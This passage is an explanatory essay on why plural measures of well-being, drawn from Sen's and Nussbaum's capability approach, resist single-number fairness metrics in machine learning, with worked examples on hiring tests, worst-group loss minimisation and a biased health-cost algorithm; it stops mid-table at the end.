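# Why plural measures of well-being resist single-number fairness metrics in machine learning

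## What are a fairness metric and a measure of well-being?

A fairness metric is a statistic that developers and auditors use to judge whether a machine learning model treats groups or individuals fairly. Such models learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones, and employers, banks and hospitals use the predictions to decide who gets an interview, a loan or a treatment. Most fairness metrics compare one quantity, such as an error rate, between groups of people. A measure of well-being, an older tool from economics and philosophy, describes how well people's lives are going in terms of money, happiness or what they are able to do.

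Fairness metrics are connected to well-being because a model's decisions change people's lives. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges well-being by what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum argues that a human life contains many distinct goods and that no single scale can measure them all. If she is right, a single-number fairness metric may miss much of what makes a decision fair or unfair to the people it affects.

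### The errors of a hiring test

Suppose an employer gives applicants a timed online test, and a model passes or fails each of them. One hundred applicants read the screen by sight. Another hundred are blind and use screen readers, which turn on-screen text into speech or braille. In each group, 50 people would do the job well and 50 would not. A confusion matrix is a table that compares predictions with real outcomes. The invented results here make one for each group.

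| Applicants | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted, would do the job well | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sighted, would not | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Screen-reader users, would do the job well | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Screen-reader users, would not | 5 | 45 | 50 |

A pass counts as a "positive" prediction. A false positive is an applicant who passes but would do the job badly, and a false negative is one who fails but would have done it well. Dividing numbers from the table gives four rates.

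| Rate | Sighted | Screen-reader users | Metric that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: passes among all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 25/100 = 25% | Demographic parity |
| False positive rate: passes among the unsuitable | 10/50 = 20% | 5/50 = 10% | Predictive equality |
| False negative rate: fails among the suitable | 10/50 = 20% | 30/50 = 60% | Equal opportunity |
| Positive predictive value: suitable people among the passes | 40/50 = 80% | 20/25 = 80% | Predictive parity |

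An employer who looked only at the last row would find nothing wrong. A pass means the same thing in both groups: four times in five, the person can do the job. Yet the test turns away suitable screen-reader users three times as often as suitable sighted applicants. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes a false negative in hiring as a denied opportunity, which is why equal opportunity concentrates on that row. (Many papers define it by the true positive rate, the share of suitable people who pass. The two versions are equivalent, since the true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate.)

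Researchers have proposed dozens of these criteria, which the same chapter sorts into three families. *Independence* means that the prediction has no statistical connection with group membership. For a pass-or-fail test, it amounts to demographic parity. *Separation* means that no such connection remains among people with the same real outcome. Its usual form is equalised odds, which requires both false positive rates and false negative rates to be equal across groups. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on the design of experiments, describes equalised odds as fairness of mistakes, in contrast to parity in who gets selected. *Sufficiency* means that real outcomes do not differ by group among people with the same prediction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this requires more than predictive parity, because the share of suitable people among those who failed must also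 match. In the example, those shares differ, since 10 of 50 sighted applicants who failed would have done the job well, compared with 30 of 75 screen-reader users.

The names of fairness metrics are confusing. "Predictive equality" and "predictive parity" are different metrics. *Fairmetrics* (2025), which describes a software package for fairness evaluation, uses "predictive equality" to mean equal false positive rates. The same metric has a plainer name, "false positive rate parity". More confusingly, when a model predicts which people are high-risk, such as borrowers who will default, "positive" usually refers to the bad outcome, so a false positive can lead to someone who would have repaid a loan being denied it.

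All of these metrics except demographic parity depend on knowing who would do the job well. In practice an employer has to use a stand-in, such as past performance ratings, and *Classification* warns that stand-ins often reflect existing injustice. If the stand-in is bad, equalizing error rates measured against it achieves little. Several of the equalities can also conflict when groups differ in their share of suitable people.

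### The measure and the rule

A fairness metric combines two decisions, which Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, separates using terms from political philosophy. The measure is what is being distributed, such as income or health. The rule is how it should be distributed, such as "equally" or "to the greatest benefit of the worst-off". Lundgard observes that machine learning researchers usually merge the two under the name "fairness metric". For instance, equal predictive accuracy takes accuracy as its measure and equality as its rule, and someone who objects to the metric may be objecting to either.

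*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) shows that the common group metrics differ in what counts as a benefit and in whose claims count, but that all of them require equality. Because they share this rule, it is easy to overlook that it is a choice. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) lists three well-known alternatives. Maximin makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Prioritarianism maximises a total in which the worse-off group counts for more. Sufficientarianism brings every group above a minimum level.

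The choice of fairness metric matters even when everyone agrees on the measure. Suppose the measure is the share of suitable applicants who pass. The current test yields 80% for sighted applicants and 40% for screen-reader users. A redesigned test would yield 70% and 44%, and a much harsher test would yield 36% for both groups.

- Equality selects the harsh test, although both groups do worse under it. Philosophers call this levelling down.
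- Maximin selects the redesigned test, because 44% is the best result on offer for the group that does worst.
- Prioritarianism, with a multiplier of 1.5 for the worse-off group, keeps the current test: 1.5 × 40 + 80 makes 140, against 136 for the redesign and 90 for the harsh test.
- Sufficientarianism with a minimum of 40% accepts the current test and the redesign and rejects the harsh one.

The measure of well-being can also be wrong, as in a medical example from Baumann and colleagues. A hospital decides which cancer patients receive a new drug. Over the following year, a patient loses no healthy life if the drug works without side effects, 0.4 units without the drug, and 0.8 units if the drug works but causes severe side effects. The drug therefore helps on average only when the chance of avoiding side effects is above one half. Patients in a minority group have lower chances, so a hospital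 that treats everyone above one half treats fewer of them. To equalise treatment rates by treating more of them, it would have to give the drug to minority patients whom it harms on average. Using demographic parity here wrongly assumes that every treatment is equally beneficial.

Most published results add a third component, a number for the distance from the rule. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows common practice and reports the absolute difference between groups, where zero means perfect parity. In the hiring test, the gap is 25 percentage points for selection rates, 40 for false negative rates and zero for positive predictive value. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that fairness metrics gauge only this distance, since no real system fulfils a rule of justice perfectly. That seems a fair description of how people use them, but the choice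 of rule and measure is still necessary because the distance can't be calculated without them.

### Resources, welfare and capabilities

What should the measure track, then, if the aim is to know how people fare? Philosophers have given three main answers.

The first measure of well-being is resources, which are things a person can possess or use. Money is the obvious example, but the political philosopher John Rawls also included opportunities, rights and liberties. In hiring, an invitation to take a test is a resource. Lundgard describes a job platform that distributes these invitations fairly between groups. The number of invitations each group receives is easy to check and looks fair. But many such tests do not work with screen readers, so a blind applicant may be invited to a test she cannot take.

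The second answer is welfare, meaning utility: pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or getting what one would choose. Its advantage is that it considers the person and not just their possessions. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it is the only thing that is. His main example is a person who is poor, overworked and ill but has been made content by social conditioning. People with little hope also learn to desire little. A blind applicant who stopped expecting job offers years ago might report no disappointment at another rejection, and a satisfaction survey would then record no problem with the test.

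Sen's own answer is capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something valuable, such as being healthy or taking part in politics. Functionings are the states and activities that a person actually achieves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates these terms with a bicycle. The bicycle is a resource, being able to get about on it is a capability, riding it is a functioning, and the pleasure of the ride is utility. A person without legs may own the bicycle and even enjoy having it, but she can't use it to get about. What someone can do with a resource depends on personal, social and environmental conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) calls conversion factors.

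Sen's contrast between fasting and starving shows why capabilities and functionings need separate names. Two people may be equally undernourished, one because she is fasting and the other because he has no food. Their functioning is the same, but the person who is fasting could eat. Similarly, in hiring, one applicant may pass the test and turn the job down, while another cannot get past the first page because her screen reader fails. Neither ends up with the job, so they would look the same in a record of jobs alone.

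Among these answers, Lundgard places error rates near resources, but claims only a resemblance. Researchers speak of "allocating" accuracy to groups, and an error rate, like an income, is easy to state as one number. Accuracy is also a means to something else, since applicants care about a correct prediction mainly for the sake of the job. This holds whether or not a person can possess accuracy, which Lundgard admits is unclear.

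### One value or several

A single-valued measure gives each person, group or system one number, such as the pass rate for each group of applicants. A multi-valued measure gives several values and keeps them separate, such as the pass rate and the share of applicants who finish without an access problem. A mixed measure also includes qualitative evidence, such as screen-reader users' written accounts of where they got stuck. Measures of resources can take any of these forms, but according to Lundgard, measures of capabilities must have several values.

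A measure that gives each option one number produces a complete ordering, in which every pair of options is ranked, ties included. With several numbers per option, the ordering may be only partial. Suppose the employer judges test designs on two indicators, the share of suitable screen-reader users who pass and the share of all users who finish without an access problem. The current test scores 40% and 50%, design P scores 60% and 70%, and design Q scores 70% and 55%. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. Both new designs dominate the current test, so the employer can rank them above it without deciding which indicator matters more. Neither new design dominates the other, because Q scores higher on the first indicator and P on the second. Sen calls the resulting ranking the "dominance partial ordering" and thinks it very unlikely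 to settle every comparison that people want to make.

Weights can decide between P and Q by setting how much each indicator counts in a combined score. If the pass rate carries 50% of the weight, P wins by 65 to 62.5. If it carries 70%, Q wins by 65.5 to 63. The two designs tie at 60%. People can agree on a choice without agreeing on the weights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Sen's example of four people who value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. Because all four value health more, they must all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health.

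### Adding across people and adding across goods

Two operations go by the name of aggregation, and an argument against one may leave the other untouched.

The first combines many people. Economists do this with a welfare function, a formula that turns the well-being levels of many people into one number for the group. The utilitarian version adds them up, and Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, notes that it gives a complete ordering of all distributions of utility. He objects that the sum ignores how utility is distributed between people. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any income as someone who is very easy to please. If we assume that utility grows with the square root of income and that the two share 100 units, the largest sum comes from giving 80 to the person who is easy to please and 20 to the disabled person, who is then disadvantaged in income as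 well. A welfare function that looks only at the worst-off person reverses the split, giving 80 to the disabled person and 20 to the other. Both formulas use the same single-valued measure of each life and differ only in how they combine lives.

The second operation combines one person's health, work, friendships and political freedom into a single level of well-being. It requires weights for these goods even if only one person exists. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen treats the plurality of goods within one person's living standard and the aggregation of many people's standards as separate problems.

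An analyst can add scores across people first or across goods first, and the order can change the result. Suppose Ruth scores 8 out of 10 for work and 2 for health, while Paul scores 4 and 6. The totals across people are 12 for work and 8 for health, and each person's own total is 10. If Ruth and Paul swap health scores, Ruth has 8 and 6 and Paul has 4 and 2. The totals for work and health stay the same, but Ruth now has 14 and Paul has 6. An analyst who adds across people first cannot tell the two situations apart, even though Paul is behind in both work and health in the second.

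A false negative rate adds across people, but it concerns only one good. For the hiring test, that good is a pass, and the rate is the share of suitable applicants in a group who were denied one. Nussbaum objects to combining several goods into one score, which this rate doesn't do. Someone could accept her argument and still think it sensible to count how many people in each group the test wrongly turned away.

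## Why do fairness methods look for one number?

Researchers favour single numbers for practical and philosophical reasons. Training a model requires one quantity to minimise. John Rawls's best-known rule of justice, which some machine learning researchers have borrowed, works only if someone can say which group is worst off. People outside an organisation also find one figure easier to check than a dozen.

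### Training minimises a single loss

A loss is a number for how bad a prediction is. In the simplest version, a wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one costs 0. Training adjusts the model's internal settings in small steps that lower the average loss over the training data. The procedure needs a single total because it has to tell whether each step is an improvement. If a step lowered one loss and raised another, the computer could not decide whether to take it without a rule for trading them off. (Researchers can train with several objectives, but then they have to supply such a rule or choose between the resulting models.)

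*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) explains how averages disadvantage small groups. A minority contributes few examples, so its errors have little effect on the average. Suppose 90% of a speech recogniser's users have a majority accent and 10% have a minority accent. Model A gets 5% of words wrong for the majority and 40% for the minority, an average of 8.5%. Model B gets 8% and 15% wrong, an average of 8.7%. Training to minimise average error selects model A, even though minority speakers would find it close to useless.

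Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the loss of the worst-off group instead. This selects model B, because 15% is lower than 40%. The new objective is still one number based on the same error rate, but it takes the maximum across groups instead of the average.

Only training needs a single number. An auditor assessing a finished model doesn't have to minimise anything, and can look at error rates, complaints and access problems side by side. Training explains why single numbers are so common in the field, but it doesn't justify judging a system only by the kind of number used to train it.

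### Finding the worst-off group

Rawls's Difference Principle allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the people who are least well off, so anyone who applies it must first identify those people. This is easy if income is the only measure, but with two goods it may be impossible until someone decides how much one is worth in terms of the other.

Suppose group P has an income of 40 and a score of 8 for political voice, while group Q has an income of 55 and a score of 3. P is 15 points behind on income and 5 points ahead on voice. Which group is worse off depends on whether a point of voice is worth more than 3 points of income.

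| Value of one point of voice | P's total | Q's total | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points of income | 40 + 16 = 56 | 55 + 6 = 61 | P |
| 3 points of income | 40 + 24 = 64 | 55 + 9 = 64 | Neither |
| 4 points of income | 40 + 32 = 72 | 55 + 12 = 67 | Q |

The choice of weight also changes which policy the Difference Principle favours. Say a government can afford either to raise P's income by 5 or to raise Q's voice by 2. If a point of voice is worth 2 points of income, the principle favours the first reform, which lifts the lowest total from 56 to 61. If a point of voice is worth 4, it favours the second, which lifts the lowest total from 67 to 72. No weight would be needed if Q had an income of 35, because Q would then have less of both goods than P.

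Nussbaum thinks this problem explains why Rawls wants a simple measure. In a passage that Lundgard quotes, she says Rawls cares about ranking people "in a definite and unilinear way". If there were several different kinds of measure, it would be unclear who is least well off, and the argument for the Difference Principle could fail.

According to Lundgard, the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who defends Rawls's use of resources, agrees that the Difference Principle needs a definite ranking. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, Pogge goes further and says he thinks any public criterion of justice must supply "not merely a partial ordinal ranking, but a complete interval ranking". An interval ranking gives the size of the gaps between people as well as their order, which matters to Pogge because a government that compensates people has to know how much to pay them. The Difference Principle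 requires only the order, since one can find the lowest position and check whether a reform raises it without knowing the size of the gaps. Still, both philosophers think that a theory like Rawls's cannot leave the position of the worst-off vague, though Pogge treats this as an objection to capabilities and Nussbaum treats it as an objection to Rawls.

Nussbaum objects that Rawls gets his definite ranking by ignoring most of what matters. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she names his commitment to wealth and income as one of three aspects of his theory that she finds difficult. A group can be reasonably well off financially, she argues, but lack what Rawls calls the social bases of self-respect. She suggests that gay and lesbian people in her own society were arguably in that position, and that disabled people would be too as their incomes rose, unless society made a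 major commitment to including them.

But Rawls's own list of primary goods, the resources that he thinks people need whatever their plans, is much longer than income and wealth. It has five parts:

- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and the political liberties
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation
- the powers of offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect.

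Pogge notes that Rawls defines socioeconomic advantage by an index that includes the last three. Rawls covers equal liberties and fair opportunity under separate principles, which take priority over the Difference Principle. So if "voice" in the example means the right to vote, a Rawlsian would equalise it first and the comparison between P and Q would not arise. If it means access to powerful positions, it belongs in the index and someone has to weight it. *John Rawls' Primary Goods Approach to Justice* calls this an indexing problem. Nussbaum's charge that Rawls looks only at income and wealth therefore seems too strong, but she is right about the difficulty, because a list of goods doesn't by itself rank people.

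Even income needs interpretation. Pogge imagines an island where only food and work matter, and shows that we could compare people by income, by income per hour or by income relative to what they produce. If one islander earns 400 for 20 hours and another earns 600 for 40 hours, the first has a lower income but a higher hourly rate. Pogge thinks Rawls would choose the hourly rate. Each measure gives a definite ranking, but the rankings differ, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which one to use.

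### Sensitivity and publicity

Lundgard calls a measure sensitive if it responds to people's differing needs and circumstances, and public if anyone can read and check it. Public measures matter because people have to be able to show when an institution has treated them unjustly. If officials used a measure that no one else could reconstruct, they could favour whomever they liked and would be hard to catch.

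Resourcists, the philosophers who measure advantage by resources, argue that a measure can't be both fully sensitive to people's circumstances and public. Anyone can count how many test invitations an employer sent to blind applicants. To adjust each result for an applicant's circumstances, the employer would have to ask about her eyesight, health, equipment and training, and she might reasonably not want to say. Outsiders could not easily check the adjusted scores, which would also be hard to compare because they would rest on different facts for different people.

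Pogge gives the fullest version of this argument. If a state is to compensate people for what they are unable to do, its citizens must agree on a list of capabilities, how to measure each one, how much weight each gets, and how far different natural endowments help people achieve them. Pogge admires Nussbaum's list, but a list completes only the first of these tasks. Sen answers that people can often agree on a range of weights, which is enough to rank many pairs of alternatives. Pogge accepts this but thinks it doesn't help, because institutions have to be specific. A tax office, for example, needs an exact amount for each person, which a partial ordering doesn't provide.

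Some of the necessary information may be impossible to get. In Pogge's model, a person's output is her working time multiplied by her effort and her talent. Suppose she produces $20 worth of goods an hour. She might be capable of $40 and working at half her capacity, or capable of $100 and working at a fifth of it. Observers usually can't tell which, and if her income depended on the answer, she would have a reason to hide her talent. A rule based on hourly income doesn't require this information.

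Pogge also worries about stigma. On his reading of the capability approach, a claimant must show that she is worse endowed than others overall, not just in one respect, because the people who would pay for her compensation have limitations too. He imagines a government office writing to tell citizens that their natural endowments are inferior. A resourcist government would guarantee everyone a fair share of resources without making that judgement, and it could still condemn the exclusion of disabled people from schools, jobs and public buildings as discrimination.

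This is a serious case, and much of it applies to machine learning. A regulator that compares fifty lenders needs the same definition of error for all of them. If each lender could choose its own twenty indicators, it could report the ones that made it look good, and applicants would find it hard to object.

But Pogge himself supplies one good reply. He thinks we should use evidence about what people can do to correct a resource measure. For instance, if many people above the poverty line are malnourished, the line may be too low, or families may be giving girls and women less than an equal share. Finding this out requires data on malnutrition, so even a resourcist government needs a second indicator to know whether the first one works.

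The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson answers Pogge more directly, arguing that a capability measure can meet the demand for a public criterion because it is objective. For example, other people can observe whether a blind applicant can finish a test, but not how satisfied she is with it. Lundgard raises a similar worry about the stigma of giving disabled people extra resources, which may imply that they are pitiable. The extra money may also fail to remove the barrier, because an employer can still refuse to change the workplace.

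Lundgard compares the measures as follows.

| Measure | Can be a single number? | Tracks a means to something else? | Sensitive? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machine learning measures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes? |

Capability measures could be public if we accept a looser standard of publicity, or if the people affected choose the indicators together. Lundgard outlines a five-step procedure for making that choice together.

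The row for machine learning measures seems oversimplified. Anyone can compare two published error rates, but verifying them requires the underlying data. In the hiring example, only the employer knows how the people it hired performed, and nobody knows how the people it rejected would have done. The "no" for sensitivity is also too general. The problem with the hiring test didn't show up in the count of invitations, but it did show up in the false negative rate of 60% among screen-reader users, which is also a single number for each group. Lundgard adds that measures of welfare can be single numbers and still be sensitive, although they are not public. A measure's sensitivity seems to depend at least as much on what it tracks as on how many values it has.

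### Worst-off users of a text predictor

Lundgard's main example of a Rawlsian method is the 2018 work by Hashimoto and colleagues, who describe predictive accuracy as a resource to allocate and try to help the group that gets the least. They focus on services that companies retrain on their users' data. People who get poor predictions tend to leave, so the next model has fewer examples from people like them and serves them even worse.

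In their model of this process, a group's size in the next round is the number of users who stay plus the number who arrive. If each group gains 1,000 new users a round and loses a share of its users equal to its error rate, a group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000 users, because 20% of 5,000 is 1,000. A group with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but small random differences grew until ordinary training had almost driven one group out.

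The researchers want to minimise the highest average loss of any group in any round. The difficulty is that companies often don't know which users belong to which group, so they can't calculate this number. The proposed method, called distributionally robust optimisation, minimises an upper limit on it instead:

1. The researchers assume a minimum size for the smallest group, such as 20% of users.
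2. They consider every way of giving some users more weight and others less, within a set distance from the real population. For a smallest share *a*, the distance is (1/*a* − 1)², which is 16 for a share of 20% and 81 for a share of 10%. This is large enough to include the case where all the weight falls on one group.
3. They find the weighting that produces the highest average loss. No group's loss can be above this figure.
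4. They train the model to make the figure as low as possible. In practice, the computer ignores every example with a loss below a cut-off and squares the excess of the rest. With a cut-off of 1, losses of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 count as 0, 0, 1 and 4.

In the simulation, the method kept the minority group's accuracy at about 80%, while under ordinary training that accuracy fell sharply after 300 rounds in most runs.

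Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the method on text prediction, using 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English by the writers' estimated demographics. They mixed the two kinds of tweet in five proportions and trained ten models, one for each combination of mixture and method. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects on an on-screen keyboard that suggested words. The researchers planned to assign 50 workers to each combination of model and dialect, or 1,000 in all. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing.

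The researchers fed the answers into their model of users who stay or leave, rather than running a live service. With the new method, median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share of users who would stay rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

Lundgard objects that nobody asked speakers of African-American English whether they wanted more accurate predictions. The researchers surveyed workers about their satisfaction but not their race or dialect, so they couldn't tell whether any workers spoke the dialect they were retyping. The satisfaction score also measured how happy workers were with the paid task, which is different from how a person feels about her own phone. Lundgard thinks speakers might welcome better predictions, since phones often mark their words as misspelled. Or they might find the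 predictions stereotyping, especially if they use the dialect partly to resist mainstream norms.

This objection is sound, but it is mostly about the measure and the choice of participants. A survey of people who speak the dialect could have answered much of it, even with one rating from 1 to 5. But a rating would not have included the reason for it. The workers' written comments suggested that they cared more about having slang completed than common words, and the researchers concluded that their loss did not quite match what satisfied people, which they could not have learned from the loss itself.

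Lundgard also doubts that the method is faithful to Rawls, because it takes the Difference Principle without the principles that come before it and replaces the primary goods with accuracy. A theory about the basic institutions of a society may also not suit a texting app. Hashimoto and colleagues took no position on whether Rawls was right, and they warned against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The examples with the highest losses may come from unusual members of a well-served group, or from an attacker, rather than from a group that has suffered discrimination.

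The experiment used bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it and now belong to an earlier period of language technology. The idea of protecting an unknown worst-off group has lasted longer. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024), which calls the 2018 method pioneering, defines the worst-off group as the fraction of training examples with the lowest utility. With 1,000 examples and a fraction of 0.2, these are the 200 that the model serves worst. A computer can find this group without demographic data, but its members may have nothing else in common, and nobody could consult them as a community.

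### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs, then offer those patients extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that was typical of the industry and affected millions of people. They found that among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

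This happened because the algorithm predicted health care costs instead of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health care system spent less on them than on White patients who were equally ill. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses. One sees a doctor whenever he needs to and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would give the first patient a higher score. The second would have to be much sicker to get the same score.

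In a 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. With 1,000 places available, 465 would go to Black patients instead of 177, so the bias cut their number by about 62%. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, includes the study in the readings for a university course on responsible data science.

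The bad proxy caused most of this failure. If the developers had predicted illness well, they could still have given each patient a single score without favouring people with better access to care. A longer list of fairness metrics would not necessarily have exposed the problem either. If every metric treated cost as the real outcome, a score that predicted cost equally well for both groups could look fair on many of them.

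The use of one number played a smaller part. The scores and costs alone gave no reason to suspect bias, and the researchers found it by comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness. This is a good reason to check scores against other evidence, but not to abandon them. A deeper problem would remain even with a perfect record of every patient's illnesses. If one patient has uncontrolled diabetes, another has severe depression and the programme has one place left, using a single score for need requires deciding how much of one condition equals how much of the other. The researchers did not test whether any score can make that comparison well.

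## Why does Nussbaum reject a common measure of well-being?

A score for medical need has to set one illness against another. Nussbaum is mainly concerned with goods that are further apart, such as health and religious freedom. She thinks that a society owes its members a decent amount of each, and that it can't pay one of these debts with the other. The argument in Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

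1. The central capabilities, which people need for a life worthy of human dignity, differ in quality as well as quantity.
2. Plenty of one capability does not make good a shortfall in another.
3. On a common scale it could, because both would be amounts of the same thing.
4. So a common scale misdescribes what a society owes its members.

The central capabilities clearly differ in quality. Health, education and safety from violence have different sources, and Nussbaum thinks that providing any of them requires understanding what is particular to it. A new clinic, for example, does nothing for free speech. But a difference in quality doesn't rule out a common scale, since apples and train tickets also differ in quality and both have a price.

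Nussbaum's argument depends mostly on the claim about shortfalls, which she supports with the example of a constitution that protects religious freedom. If the government violates that freedom, people have a claim against it even if they are comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect. Suppose it closes their temple and offers each of them a second vote in elections. They might like the extra vote, but they would still have nowhere to worship. Courts sometimes award money for violations of rights, but a government that kept the temple closed and paid its members every year would still be violating their freedom.

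Nussbaum made a related point in 2003 about willingness to pay, which economists use as a common scale. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Suppose the typical rider would pay $300 a year and the typical citizen $30. On this scale, a helmet law costs a rider ten times as much as losing the vote costs a citizen. Nussbaum thinks the vote matters more, because citizens can claim it as a matter of justice. Losing it is "a cost of a distinctive kind", however little they would pay to keep it. A defender of common scales could fairly reply that this example only shows willingness to pay is a bad scale, but they would still have to explain how a better one could handle the temple case.

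The third premise is true of weighted sums. Suppose an analyst scores health and religious freedom from 0 to 10 and sets a minimum of 5 for each. She wants weights that prevent any surplus of health from hiding a lack of religious freedom. Since the largest surplus is 5 points, one point of religious freedom must count for more than five points of health. To protect health in the same way, one point of health must count for more than five points of religious freedom, and no pair of weights meets both conditions.

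However, the analyst doesn't have to add the two scores. She could give each person the lower one, so that someone with 10 for health and 0 for religious freedom would get 0. Each person would still have a single number, but a high score for one good couldn't hide a low score for the other. This method still assumes that a 4 for health is as bad as a 4 for religious freedom, and it ignores any improvement in the higher score. But Nussbaum's argument, at least as it stands, doesn't exclude it, because the argument only excludes scales on which an amount of one good can replace an amount of another.

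### Ten capabilities and their thresholds

Nussbaum's list has ten entries:

- life, meaning a life of normal length
- bodily health, including food and shelter
- bodily integrity, which covers free movement, safety from violence and choice about sex and having children
- senses, imagination and thought, supported by education and free expression
- emotions, such as being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger
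- practical reason, or being able to form a view of the good and plan one's life
- affiliation, which means living with others and having the social bases of self-respect
- living in relation to other species and the natural world
- play
- control over one's environment, through politics, property and work.

The list is a proposal, and anyone can argue that an item doesn't belong. Nussbaum defends guaranteeing play, which might seem odd, by arguing that many women do a paid job and then all the housework and care at home, leaving them little room for friendship, politics or their own health. She also thinks play is part of a worthwhile life and not just a means to one.

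Each entry is what Nussbaum calls a combined capability, which includes a person's trained abilities and the outside conditions that let her use them. The blind applicant from the hiring example may have every skill the job requires, but if her screen reader can't open the test, she has only the internal part of the capability to work.

Sen has declined to endorse a list like this, Nussbaum thinks out of respect for democratic debate. She agrees that each nation should work out the details for itself, but argues that a theory of justice has to specify which freedoms matter, because some are trivial and others are bad. At a public discussion in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself, although people can misuse it, just as men can misuse their strength. This did not satisfy Nussbaum, who says that an employer's freedom to discriminate by race is unjust by definition.

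Nussbaum uses the ten capabilities as her measure, and her rule is sufficientarian, meaning that every citizen should reach an ample threshold on all ten. She leaves open what justice requires above that level. For some capabilities, though, only equality is enough. Giving women half as many votes as men would insult them even if half were plenty to influence an election. Housing does not require equality, since people can have decent homes without having identical ones.

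Nussbaum thinks a threshold should be "aspirational but not utopian", and that each nation should set its own within limits. She admires Adam Smith's praise for free elementary schooling in Scotland, but thinks that someone with only that education would now struggle to find work. Nussbaum (2014), in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, says that no nation fully meets her list. She approves of India's 2010 decision to make schooling an enforceable right before it had the schools and teachers to provide it, because some states had already come close to doing so.

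She has also become less willing to let thresholds vary between countries. She used to think that Germany's history justified banning antisemitic publications that the United States should allow. After bans on books about Hinduism in India, she decided that governments would abuse any exception based on history, and she now defends a high and nearly uniform threshold for free speech. Where a threshold is set can determine whether a publication is banned, and critics who accept that capabilities are plural can still dispute every threshold.

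### The obvious question and the tragic question

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes two questions that a hard choice can raise. The obvious question is what to do, and the tragic question is whether any option is free of serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares the gains and losses from each option, helps with the obvious question. In Nussbaum's view, it doesn't help anyone ask or answer the tragic question, and it often makes the obvious question look like the only one.

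Nussbaum's main example is about poor parents in India who keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. If an analyst values a year of school at 500 and the wages at 400, school comes out ahead by 100, but the family goes hungry. If the analyst values the wages at 600 instead, work comes out ahead by 100, but the child doesn't learn to read. A choice between two bus routes could have the same margin of 100, so the margin doesn't show that either choice here does the family serious harm.

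Someone who asks the tragic question notices that both options deny people something they can claim as a matter of justice. Nussbaum thinks they should then ask how to create a future in which parents don't face this choice. In her 2011 account, the state of Kerala did this by introducing flexible school hours and a nutritious midday meal worth more to families than the wages they lost, and the programme nearly wiped out illiteracy. India's Supreme Court later ordered government schools throughout the country to serve the meal.

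In her slightly different later account, Tamil Nadu pioneered the meal, Kerala adopted it, and the court began issuing its orders in 2001. The orders specify calories and grams of protein, and officials update them as medical knowledge and resources change. Nussbaum also credits both states with limiting corruption.

The case shows that a relatively poor state could remove a tragic choice, but it is less clear that anyone did so by asking the tragic question. Nussbaum doesn't describe how officials in either state reasoned. Someone who cared only about enrolment might also have thought of free lunches, and a cost-benefit analyst might have recommended them if they had been among the options. The real advantage of asking seems to be that someone who sees that both options wrong the child has reason to look for a third, whereas an analyst with a clear winner has little.

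Richer countries have similar conflicts. Nussbaum mentions single mothers in the United States who must work full-time under welfare rules even when they can't get good childcare. Here too, she looks for policies that would remove the conflict, such as family leave and public care for children and the elderly.

### Why a better option can still wrong someone

Sen also thinks that tragic choices are a problem for standard economics, but he thinks the problem lies in ranking. As Nussbaum reports his view, economists usually demand a complete ordering of all situations. In a tragic case neither option ranks above the other, so any good ordering will have gaps.

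Nussbaum thinks Sen is probably right that the demand for a complete ordering is misguided, but she denies that every tragic choice is a gap in the ordering. In Aeschylus's play *Seven Against Thebes*, Eteocles must fight his brother or let an army destroy his city. Losing the city would clearly be worse, but killing his brother is still a horrible wrong. There are therefore four kinds of choice, depending on whether someone can rank the options and whether every option wrongs somebody.

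| | One option is clearly better | Neither option ranks above the other |
|---|---|---|
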